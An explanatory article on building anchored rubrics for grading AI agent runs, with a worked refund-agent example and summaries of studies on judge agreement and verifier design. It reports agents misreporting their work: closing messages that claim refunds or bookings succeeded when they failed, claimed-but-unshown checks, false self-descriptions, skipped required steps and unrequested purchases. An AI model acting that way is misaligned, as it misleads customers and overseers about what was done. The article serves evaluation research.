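# Writing anchored rubrics for evaluating AI agent behaviour

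## What a rubric for agent runs contains and what it grades

A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use them to grade the models' output. Grading an AI agent requires a different sort of rubric from grading an essay or a chatbot's answer, because an agent also takes actions. It works through a task over many steps, calling tools such as a payment system or a customer database and acting on the results.

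### Runs, transcripts and end states

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to finish. Agents vary from run to run, so evaluators usually run each task several times. The transcript is the full record of a run's messages, tool calls and tool results. The end state is what is true in the files, databases or accounts afterwards, whatever the agent says about it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, makes the same distinction but calls a run a "trial" and an end state an "outcome". In its example, a flight-booking agent may end the conversation by saying that the flight is booked, but the end state is whether the database holds a reservation.

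Agents often claim success in runs that failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families on tau2-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program compares the final database state with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed that comparison. In 45% of the airline failures and 48% of the retail failures, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by saying that a refund had been sent or a return submitted. In telecom the figure was 3%. This may be because the simulated telecom customer can also check the state, but Advani treats that explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on 15 cases in a single domain.

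Advani gave transcripts to five other LLMs, all released in 2024 or 2025, and asked them to judge whether the agent had finished its task. None scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to take confident closing language as proof of completion.

The opposite mismatch occurs when an agent leaves the database exactly as it should be but skips a required check or misstates the company's policy along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and found violations in 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. An LLM judge identified the violations, so any mistakes it made affect that range. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58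 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score contained at least one procedural violation. Some of these violations are minor. One of the most common in that study was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the agent's instructions forbade but which need not affect the customer.

Whoever writes the rubric has to decide which record the grader should use to check each requirement. A grader who looks only at the end state will pass an agent that issued a refund without checking the customer's identity. The transcript's last message isn't enough either, because the agent may say it issued a refund when it didn't.

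### Which questions need a rubric

Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and humans. Code graders are programs that query a database, run tests or count the turns in a conversation. They are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject good answers in an unexpected form. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader marked 96.12 wrong when the reference answer was "96.124991…". Its score rose to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup. Model graders can handle free text and nuance, but they cost more than code, can give different verdicts on the same run, and need calibration against human graders. Human experts set the standard for both, but are too expensive to grade every run.

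A judge is anyone or anything that applies a rubric, and an LLM judge is a language model in that role. A code check is a program that tests a requirement without judgement. Anthropic recommends code where possible, LLM judges where necessary and humans sparingly, for validation. Anthropic's guide gives a sample set of graders for a refund conversation. Code can check that the refund went through, that its amount was at most 100, that the agent called the identity-verification tool and that the conversation stayed within ten turns. It can't easily check whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, or kept its answer to what the policy lookup had returned, so a judge has to assess these using written criteria. It still makes sense to list the code-checkable requirements in the same document, so that nobody mistakes the judge's criteria for the whole standard.

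Advice differs somewhat on how much of the path to grade. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced, because checks on an exact sequence of tool calls penalize agents that find another valid route. Opus 4.5 once failed a tau2-bench flight task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The findings of Cao and colleagues support grading the path, because otherwise corrupt successes count as successes. The two positions are compatible if the rubric covers the path only where the product has a rule about it. For example, it would cover whether the agent verified identity before paying out, which the guide's sample requires, but usually not which of two orders the agent looked up first.

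### One grade or several

A judge can give a run one overall grade or a separate grade for each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls the single grade holistic and the separate grades analytic. It reserves "atomic" for rubrics that go further and reduce every criterion to one yes-or-no proposition. It defines a proper rubric as a clearly structured set of explicit criteria that divide into independent units and that different evaluators can verify for themselves. It regards holistic grading as a precursor to such rubrics.

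*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source grading framework, gives three reasons for grading each criterion separately. A judge who grades everything at once tends to let one quality affect the grade for another, such as marking an agent correct because it is courteous. Separate grades also let the developer measure how well judges agree on each criterion and find any that they can't apply consistently. Finally, a failed criterion shows the developer what to fix, which an overall score of 6 out of 10 doesn't. The framework calls the LLM judge separately for each criterion and allows the verdict "cannot assess" when the record doesn't contain the answer.

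This approach requires more judging and more writing. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation.

Criteria are mainly binary or graded. A binary criterion is either met or not met and suits requirements with a threshold, such as a refund that must equal the order total. A graded criterion has several ordered levels and suits qualities that come in degrees, such as how clearly the agent explained a refusal. More levels give more information but make it harder for judges to choose the exact level. On a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that an LLM judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one binary criterion and 38–58% of the time on four graded ones, where it was within one level in 85–93% of cases. One binary criterion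 is too few to show that the binary form is more reliable in general. The length of the scale also matters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the closest agreement between humans and LLM judges on a 0–5 scale and the weakest on 0–10.

### The four parts of an anchored rubric

An anchored rubric attaches each score to described behaviour. It has four parts, shown here for an invented flight-booking agent.

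| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | One requirement, graded on its own | The agent tells the customer the full price before charging the card |
| Anchors | Descriptions of the observable behaviour that earns each score level | 2: states the total, fees included, before the charge. 1: states the fare before the charge but omits a fee. 0: states no price before the charge |
| Evidence requirement | The record that the judge must inspect and cite before scoring | The message giving the price, the tool call that made the charge, and the amount in the payment record |
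| Hard fail | A stated event that fails or caps the run regardless of its other scores | The agent charges a card without the customer's consent |

Without the anchors, two judges could agree on every fact of a run and still disagree about whether a missing baggage fee deserves a 1 or a 0. The evidence requirement guards against a judge who accepts the agent's claims without checking them. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, an Anthropic tutorial on grading an agent's work, warn that an LLM grader's default failure is to approve everything. Because of the hard fail, an agent that takes someone's money can't make up the lost points by being polite and efficient.

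Rubrics come from education, where a rubric, strictly defined, has both criteria and descriptions of work at each level. Neither a checklist, which has no levels, nor a 1-to-5 rating scale without descriptions meets this definition. Anchored scales come from personnel psychology, where employers needed to rate job performance. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) applied a format proposed by Smith and Kendall to the rating of engineers.

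### Measuring whether judges agree

If a rubric is clear, different judges should give the same run the same grade. The simplest measure of this is percentage agreement, the share of runs to which two judges give the same grade. Suppose two judges grade 100 runs as follows.

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A passes** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **Judge A fails** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
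| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two judges agreed on 85 of the 100 runs, and 80 of those were runs that both passed. At least one judge failed each of the other 20, and they agreed on only 5 of these. Because both judges passed nearly every run, they would have agreed on most runs even if each had assigned the same number of passes at random.

Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

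Judge A passes 88% of runs and judge B passes 87%. If they assigned passes at random at those rates, both would pass a run 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of the time and both would fail it 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56% of the time, so chance agreement is 78.12%. The observed agreement is 85%, which gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

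A high pass rate makes raw agreement misleading in this way. A judge who passed every run without reading it would agree with judge A 88% of the time, more often than judge B did, but kappa would be zero. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of errors that models make about remote-sensing images, prefers kappa to plain accuracy on lopsided data for the same reason. Kappa can also be higher when raw agreement is lower. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges grade research reports against binary criteria, the judges agreed on 78.5% of decisions, less than in the example above, but kappa was 0.53. For graded criteria, a weighted version of kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

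Developers often want to test an LLM judge against a human reference, the grades agreed on by people who have examined the runs carefully. Balanced accuracy suits this case better than kappa, which treats the two judges as equals. It averages the share of truly failing runs that the judge fails and the share of truly passing runs that it passes. If judge A's verdicts are the human reference, judge B passes 80 of the 88 good runs (91%) and fails 5 of the 12 bad ones (42%). Its balanced accuracy is therefore 66%, compared with 50% for a judge that passes every run.

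In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that balanced accuracy is the right measure for choosing a judge. They object to kappa because it shifts with the pass rate. A judge that is right about 90% of failing runs and 90% of passing runs has a kappa of 0.80 when half the runs fail, but about 0.24 when 2% fail. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90 in both cases.

The choice of measure can also change which judge looks better. Collot and colleagues describe two judges tested on 1,000 items, of which 83 were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other items, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

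Balanced accuracy has its own weakness when failures are scarce, because each failing run has a large effect on the score. With 12 failing runs in the reference, judge B's score would rise by about four points if it caught one more. Kappa remains the natural choice when two people grade independently and nobody has settled the right answer. It is sensible to report the full table of counts with either number.

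### What the scores are for

Developers use rubric scores to decide whether an agent is ready for release. A pass rate that looks adequate for a single run can be poor for a product people use repeatedly. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per run has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Teams also use scores to compare versions, for instance when deciding whether to switch to a new model. In a conference talk published by Anthropic (2026), a team described a rubric-driven system, built from real users' projects, that reports on quality, cost and errors in under six hours for each model change. Collot and colleagues show that an imperfect judge makes the difference between two versions look smaller than it is. The measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by the sum of the judge's two rates minus one. For judge B that factor is 0.91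 + 0.42 − 1, or 0.33, so a version whose true pass rate is ten points higher would appear only about three points better.

A rubric can also control a run in progress. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a grader that works in a separate context, checks the agent's work against the rubric, and returns it for revision until it passes or the attempts run out. Nowicki and Bhat show a research brief that needed three passes. The grader rejected the second version because it cited a company's press release where the rubric required an annual or quarterly report.

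Finally, rubric scores can be used as training rewards, the numbers that reinforcement learning pushes a model to increase. Chen and colleagues trace the growth of this practice to open-ended tasks, where a program can't verify the answer as it can in mathematics or coding. A badly written rubric does more harm in training than in evaluation. A loose criterion in an evaluation produces a wrong score that someone may notice, but a model trained on that criterion learns to satisfy it. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that low-quality rubrics can mislead the models that supply the reward.

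## From product intent to separate criteria

A team building an agent can usually say what it wants in a sentence. Judges can't grade against that sentence directly, because two of them may read it differently and reach different verdicts on the same run. The team can turn it into criteria in four steps:

1. State the intent, including any rules the agent must follow.
2. List the ways in which a run could betray it.
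3. For each failure, name the behaviour that would show it in the transcript or the end state.
4. Write one criterion for each behaviour.

### Starting from failures

The second step starts from mistakes rather than a description of a good run because people who disagree about the ideal run can often still agree that a particular mistake would do harm. Maloo (2026) makes this argument in *KWBench* and applies it to 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an acquisition offer. A model reads the case documents and writes what the task calls for, and an LLM judge grades the result. Each mandatory criterion corresponds to a specific mistake and the damage it would cause.

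One task asks for the goals of a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. He has driven three colleagues away, he once sued a former employer for wrongful termination, and he is the only person who understands three critical systems. Maloo took each goal that a manager would conventionally write and asked what the engineer could argue about it in court. Three of the resulting criteria are:

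| Criterion | Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal depends on the engineer alone | A goal requires teamwork | He says his colleagues refused to cooperate, and the manager can't disprove it |
| Every goal is objective | A goal is to "improve communication" | The manager can't prove that he missed it |
| Documenting his systems is a primary goal | He remains the only person who understands them | The company can't let him go without putting its operations at risk |

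Maloo predicted these mistakes before testing any model, and all 16 models then failed at least one mandatory criterion on the task. The predicted mistakes are also a check on the rubric. If an answer that makes them would still pass, the rubric is too easy.

An agent can satisfy a rubric made up only of prohibitions by doing nothing. For example, an agent that refuses every refund would meet a criterion that prohibits overpaying customers. Maloo's guidelines therefore call for at least 40% of the criteria to test whether the agent proposes solutions.

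KWBench grades written work rather than agent runs, with one LLM judge and no human baseline. Its results don't show that rubrics built from failures produce more accurate grades than other rubrics. The argument for the method is that failures are easier to agree on.

### The refund agent

From here on, the example is an invented agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. It can check a customer's identity, look up orders, read the refund policy, issue refunds and write to the customer. The policy allows a refund of an item's price, without the delivery charge, within 30 days of delivery. It also requires an identity check before the agent acts on an account. The shop's intent is for the agent to "resolve refund requests quickly, within policy, and leave the customer clear about what happened".

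Applying the four steps to that sentence gives five criteria:

| Part of the intent | Failure | Behaviour that would show it | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within policy | A stranger gets money or details from a customer's account | The agent acts on the account before the identity check succeeds | Identity checked before account action | 2 |
| Within policy | The agent refunds an order that doesn't qualify, or refuses one that does | It decides without reading the policy and the order, or contrary to them | Eligibility decided from policy and order record | 3 |
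| Within policy | The customer gets too much or too little | The refund differs from what the policy gives for that order | Correct refund amount | 3 |
| Customer clear about what happened | The customer believes something false about the refund | The last message doesn't match the records | Truthful closing message | 3 |
| Quickly | The customer wastes time | The agent asks for something the customer has already said or the order record shows | No needless questions | 1 |

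The weights add up to 12 and reflect how much harm each failure does. A wrong decision, a wrong amount or a false message always leaves the customer or the shop worse off, so the criteria covering these failures each have a weight of 3. A skipped identity check does harm only when the person asking isn't the customer, and a needless question is only annoying. Another team could reasonably choose different weights.

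With these weights, a run that skips the identity check and does everything else well still scores 10 out of 12, or 83%. A team that finds this unacceptable can make skipping the check a hard fail, much as KWBench gives zero to any answer that fails a mandatory criterion.

### Four defects in a set of criteria

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how criteria go wrong. It describes the Universal Verifier, the team's LLM judge for agents that carry out tasks on websites by clicking and typing. An LLM writes a rubric for each task, and the system then grades the run from the agent's actions and screenshots. Early versions wrote poor rubrics, which the team traced to several recurring defects. Four of them concern the criteria themselves, and a person writing a rubric by hand could introduce any of them.

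One task asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The early rubric added requirements the user had not requested, with points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Under the improved rubric, which covered only what the task needed, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

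The refund rubric would have this defect if it included a criterion for apologizing. Apologizing may be a good idea, but it isn't part of the shop's intent. With a weight of 2, the criterion would lower the score of an otherwise perfect run without an apology to 12 out of 14. If the shop wants apologies, it should add them to the intent first. The identity check isn't part of the intent either, but it belongs in the rubric because the policy requires it.

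A subtler version of this defect is a criterion that tests something close to what the user asked for, but not the same. An automated revision of the verifier's prompts added a rule against this, with the example that a count of remote job postings doesn't answer a question about how many people work remotely.

**Overlapping criteria can penalize one error more than once.** A criterion such as "the refund complies with policy" would overlap with the criteria for eligibility and amount, so the agent would lose points twice for a single overpayment. The remedy is to merge the overlapping criteria or cut the redundant one. Maloo's test is whether meeting one criterion automatically means meeting another. For the reasoning benchmark *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ask their expert authors for criteria that are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, meaning they don't overlap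 and leave nothing out.

Merging two criteria doesn't help when they test different things but the second depends on the first. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to list the members of two boy bands and report the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is a letter longer, and then looked up his net worth. The verifier took points off for the choice but not for the lookup, because it judges each step by whether it was reasonable given the information the agent had at that point.

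The refund rubric needs the same rule. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on an $80 item that arrived 41 days ago, and the agent misreads the date and refunds $80. If the amount criterion measures the refund against what the customer was owed, which is nothing, the agent loses 3 points for eligibility and 3 more for the amount. If it is based on the refund the agent had decided to grant, the agent loses only the 3 eligibility points and scores 9 out of 12. An agent that also refunded the delivery charge would have made a second mistake and should score 6.

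In early versions of the verifier, a single LLM call wrote the rubric and scored the run, so the model saw the run before it wrote the criteria. It tended to write criteria lenient enough for the agent to meet, or criteria that matched what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues fixed this by having the model write the rubric from the task alone.

The one exception is a separate step that looks for unrequested actions with lasting effects and adds them to the rubric, because nobody can list in advance every way a task might go wrong. This step caught an agent that put a car part in the shopping cart when the user had only asked to compare shipping options.

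*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and routinely adds criteria after seeing runs. It trains agents with rubric scores as the reward. For each task, an LLM proposes criteria from the instructions, then extends them after looking at each of six runs. The LLM merges the proposals into one list and grades all six runs against it, so no run gets a rubric tailored to it alone. The benefit was modest and depended on the rest of the training method. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the success rate was 82.1% with the added criteria and 81.1% with a fixed rubric. When the training also assigned credit to individual steps, the rates were 85.3% and 81.9%. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks, the added criteria raised the success rate by 2.1 points with step credit but lowered it by 1.2 points without step credit.

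These results concern training. In an evaluation, a team can't compare this month's agent with last month's if the rubric changes with each batch of runs. If the team discovers a new kind of failure, it can still add a criterion for it, as long as it regrades every run it wants to compare.

**Some rubrics count conditional criteria when they don't apply.** A user asked an agent to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on certain dates, or to say if there were no flights. The price criterion, worth 4 of the 13 points, applies only if there is a flight. The Universal Verifier marks such criteria as conditional and, when the condition isn't met, leaves them out of both the points earned and the points available. Gandhi and colleagues treat "not applicable" verdicts the same way.

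In the refund rubric, the amount criterion is conditional because a correct refusal involves no amount. Suppose the agent correctly refuses a request but asks one needless question. It scores 8 out of 9, or 89%, when the amount criterion is left out. The score would be 67% if that criterion counted as failed and 92% if it counted as passed.

The amount criterion should apply whenever the agent decides to grant a refund. If it applied only when the agent issued one, it would not cover an agent that promised a refund and never sent it.

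### Process and outcome

The Universal Verifier reports two results for each run. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

process score = points earned / points available, counting only the criteria that apply

The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues assume that such a user cares mainly about the primary intent. The user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying an unrequested warranty.

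The two results differ mainly when something outside the agent's control blocks the task. Rosset and colleagues list obstacles such as login walls, sold-out products and searches with no matching results. An agent that hits one and reports it clearly keeps its process points, even though the outcome is a failure. It loses process points for avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product, claiming success without evidence, skipping a required step or giving up after one failed attempt.

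The definition of outcome needs a change for the refund agent. A customer who receives a refund that the policy forbids will happily consider the task done, but the shop won't. The outcome question should therefore be whether the request ended as the policy and the order record require. The two results then look like this for five invented runs:

| Run | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds the right amount and tells the customer so | 12/12 | Success |
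| The agent submits the right amount, but the payment system is down. It retries, then tells the customer that the refund hasn't gone through | 12/12 | Failure |
| The agent misreads the delivery date and refunds an order that is too old | 9/12 | Failure |
| The agent correctly refuses a refund after asking one needless question | 8/9 | Success |
| The agent skips the identity check, but the customer is genuine and the refund is right | 10/12 | Success |

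If we scored only the outcome, the payment failure and the misread date would look equally bad, even though the first calls for a more reliable payment system and the second for a better agent. The last run is a corrupt success of the kind Cao and colleagues described, and only the process score reveals it.

Process and outcome results can differ widely. When the Universal Verifier graded two agents on three sets of web tasks, the share of runs with a good process was 8 to 24 percentage points higher than the share with a successful outcome. The largest gap was for an agent built on GPT-5, which had a good process in 63.5% of runs and a successful outcome in 39.9%.

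People also find process harder to judge than outcome. When pairs of annotators independently graded the same web runs, their agreement (kappa) was 0.57 for outcome and 0.45 for process. A team will probably see more disagreement about whether an agent's question was needless than about whether the refund arrived.

### How well the verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a new benchmark of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts graded 140 of the runs. Annotators managed by the company Browserbase graded another 106, usually with two people per run. The researchers compared the verifier with WebVoyager and WebJudge, two earlier LLM judges that work without a rubric. They also upgraded both judges to GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier.

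The results for outcome on the 140 in-house runs were as follows. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passed, and the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that the judge failed.

| Judge | Model | Kappa with humans | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
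| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |

The Universal Verifier almost never passes a failed run, but it fails about a third of the successful ones. Its balanced accuracy is about 0.84, while neither of the other judges gets above 0.73 with either model. Giving the older judges a better model made them stricter but did little to improve their overall agreement with people, so the verifier's design seems to matter. But that design includes much more than the rubric. The verifier also selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and Rosset and colleagues attribute much of its performance to that step.

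These figures probably make the verifier look better than it is, because its developers used the same 140 runs to improve it. The Browserbase runs are a better test in that respect, and on them the verifier's kappa for outcome was 0.58, with 8% false positives. But those figures use grades that the annotators settled on after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Against the grades they gave beforehand, its kappa was 0.39, and it failed 62% of the runs that people had passed. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore holds for blind process grades, where its kappa was 0.43, but not for blind outcome grades, where the kappa between two people was 0.57.

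The annotators changed about 17% of their outcome grades after seeing the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. They may have deferred to it, but some of the changes were clearly corrections. In one run, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set all the right filters and an annotator passed the run, but the verifier's reasoning included a cheaper car that was visible in the results.

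Rosset and colleagues estimate that good rubric design alone accounted for roughly half of the gain in kappa during development, and they call the estimate anecdotal. It comes from a curve that rises from near zero to about 0.7 over 32 experiments. Each version built on the changes before it, so the effect of any single change can't be isolated from the curve. Even with identical prompts, kappa for outcome ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, partly because the LLM writes a somewhat different rubric each time.

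In a more controlled comparison, Rosset and colleagues tested whether it matters which model writes the rubric. Several models graded the in-house runs, first with their own rubrics and then with rubrics written by GPT-5.2. All the models followed the same instructions for writing criteria. Switching rubrics changed each model's kappa for outcome by at most 0.07, no more than the variation between identical runs. With the GPT-5.2 rubrics, the models' kappas ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. So when models followed the same instructions, the choice of model mattered more for grading than for writing the criteria.

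### When a single grade does better

A study from the research organization RAND seems to point the other way. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using an LLM as a judge and recommend the simplest. In this single-rubric method, the judge receives the whole rubric, with a description of each score, and returns one grade in one call. Two of the alternatives split the work up:

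- In criteria decomposition, an LLM breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm sets their weights using artificial examples.
- In the list-of-items method, the judge makes a separate yes-or-no call for each item that an answer should contain, and a program adds up the results.

The other two methods used software to rewrite or optimize the judge's instructions. Dev and colleagues measured error as the average distance from an expert's grade, as a fraction of the scale. They report that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that is relative to weaker judge models using a single rubric, not relative to decomposition. The direct comparisons for GPT-4.1, one of the five judges tested, are more informative:

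| Material graded | Single rubric | Split grading | Method of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 student essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | Decomposition |
| 596 replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | Decomposition |
| 48 answers to biology questions | 0.120 | 0.144 | List of items |
| 70 agent runs | 0.038 | 0.086 | List of items |

All five judges had higher error with the list of items than with the single rubric on both the essays and the harmful requests. The difference ranged from negligible to about four points on a 100-point scale for the essays, and from 9 to 25 points for the harmful requests. On the biology questions, the list did better for the three smaller judges and worse for the two larger ones.

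Only the last row covers agent runs. In these runs, an agent tried to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software interface, and a biologist graded its success from 0 to 6. The single rubric had a lower error than the list of items for all five judges, but the margins of error overlapped in every case. This is some evidence against grading agent runs item by item. Dev and colleagues didn't test decomposition on these runs.

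The judges in the study were also older models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models might handle either method differently.

The comparison also favours a single grade in some ways. The experts graded each essay as a whole, so a judge that did the same was imitating them directly. For the agent runs, a single score for how well an agent completed one kind of order may be all anyone needs. The refund rubric also has to show which of several unrelated things went wrong, but Dev and colleagues measured how close the final grade was to the expert's, not whether the judge found the right faults.

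Decomposition may have done poorly partly because, as Dev and colleagues suspect, the weights fitted the artificial examples too closely and didn't carry over to real answers. That is a reason to be wary of setting weights by algorithm without real graded runs, but it isn't evidence against weights that a team chooses for reasons it can state. The single rubrics were also specific; the one for essays described the work that earned each score from 1 to 6.

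Finally, a judge can score separate criteria in a single call. The Universal Verifier writes distinct criteria, gathers evidence for each, and then scores them all in one final call. KWBench makes a separate call for every criterion, as does Rao and Callison-Burch's framework. Dev and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the extra calls are worthwhile, at least for short lists and capable judges. The refund agent's five criteria fit easily into one call that returns five verdicts. The team can try this cheaper arrangement first and compare it with five separate calls on runs that people have already graded.

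## Observable criteria and vague ones

A criterion is observable if two judges who know the product's rules (such as the shop's 30-day limit on refunds) could settle whether a run meets it by pointing to the same part of the record. For "identity checked before account action", both judges would point to the result of the identity check and the agent's first action on the account, and see which came first.

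A criterion can be observable even if a program can't check it. Someone has to read the closing message to judge whether it is truthful, but two readers can compare the same sentence with the same payment record. Criteria that aren't observable usually concern intention, effort or general quality.

The criterion "The agent tries to be honest" is about intention. Judges can establish that a message contradicts the payment record, but not whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. Under the refund rubric, they check only whether the closing message matches the records, so a lie and an honest mistake score the same. A developer would like to know which occurred, because the two need different fixes, but the customer gets false information in both cases.

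The criterion "The agent checks its work carefully" is about effort. In *AGENTHABIT*, a benchmark of how agents go about everyday tasks, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead have judges label what the transcript shows. The judges look at the agent's first checkable result and record whether the agent checked it with a tool, showed a check by hand, claimed a check without showing it, or did none of these. Giving unsupported claims their own label is useful because such claims are easy to make. When the researchers told Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, to say that it had checked its result but not to show how, the frequency of that label rose from 2% to 47%.

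Asking an agent how it behaves can't replace reading the transcript. Song and colleagues asked 14 models how they usually revise their work after criticism, and in 96% of the answers the models said they name their own mistake and correct it. When they revised work after criticism in actual runs, they did this 23% of the time.

Two judges can reasonably disagree about a criterion of general quality, such as "the agent provides good service", because each can point to different parts of the record. Song and colleagues had three LLM judges assess 408 runs by answering 23 questions about visible behaviour and rating how well the agent's conduct fitted ten broad human values. Agreement between judges, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.72 for behaviour and 0.38 for values. AC1 corrects for chance as kappa does but is less sensitive to lopsided data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the value ratings,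 because scores of 4 and 5 counted as complete disagreement.

People also disagree about visible behaviour. When three annotators answered the 23 questions for 17 runs, all three chose the same label in only 47% of cases, and two of the three agreed in another 46%.

### Rewriting three vague criteria

The following rewrites are for the invented refund agent. The third assumes that the shop honours the policy in force on the day of the order.

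| Vague criterion | Rewrite | What judges would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Handles the customer professionally | Two criteria: no message insults, mocks or blames the customer; every refusal gives the policy rule behind it | The offending sentence, or the refusal without a reason |
| Uses tools efficiently | The agent doesn't repeat a successful tool call unless something has happened since that could change the result | The two identical calls and the steps between them |
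| Uses up-to-date information | Before deciding, the agent reads the policy that was in force on the day of the order, and its decision follows that version | The policy lookup, the dates of the policy and the order, and the decision |

A judge who fails a run for unprofessional conduct now has to quote a sentence, so the developer learns what to change. But an agent could answer a distressed customer with one curt line of policy and still meet both criteria. Judges could also disagree about what "blames" covers. "You contacted us 11 days too late" states a fact, but some judges would read it as blame. The team can settle that case by adding an example sentence that passes and one that fails, but it can't list every way an agent might be cold.

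The rewrite for tools catches obvious waste without setting a limit on the number of calls. It misses an agent that opens ten different orders when the customer has already given the order number. A limit would catch that agent, but it might also penalize one that sensibly retries a failed payment. Song and colleagues sort runs by the number of web searches (0, 1–3, 4–8, and 9 or more). They don't treat any of these groups as best, because one user planning a trip may want a few quick suggestions and another may want a detailed report with sources. A team can use a count as a criterion only after deciding how much work the task needs.

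The rewritten criterion for up-to-date information separates an agent that read the policy from one that relied on memory and happened to be right. Its drawbacks are that an agent that remembered the policy correctly now fails, and an agent that read a page the shop forgot to update passes. The requirement that the decision follow the policy is also necessary, because looking up the policy doesn't show that the agent used it.

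### Vague words

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguous words, which have several meanings, from vague ones, which have one meaning with a fuzzy boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" is vague because no exact height makes a person tall. Many words are both. If a criterion asks the refund agent to explain its decision clearly, "clearly" could mean in plain language or with every reason included. Even if the team chooses plain language, some explanations will be borderline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a definition can remove the ambiguity but leave the judge to decide the borderline cases.

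Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword to find the types on which judges disagree most. They used the research reports on which their two LLM judges had agreed 78.5% of the time.

| Type of criterion | Decisions | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
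| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

The high disagreement rate for critical analysis is unsurprising, since judges can easily differ over whether a report assesses a method's limitations. But judges disagreed more often on quantitative criteria than on criteria about depth, even though quantitative criteria sound easier to settle. The quantitative figure is weak evidence, because the 30 decisions come from ten criteria, each applied to three reports. Rao and Callison-Burch also warn that the categories overlap and that the analysis is only descriptive. It doesn't show that rewriting the criteria would make judges agree more often.

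In three quarters of the cases where the judges differed, Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion as met and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked it as unmet. So many of the disagreements may have been about how much was enough to meet the criterion, rather than about what its words meant.

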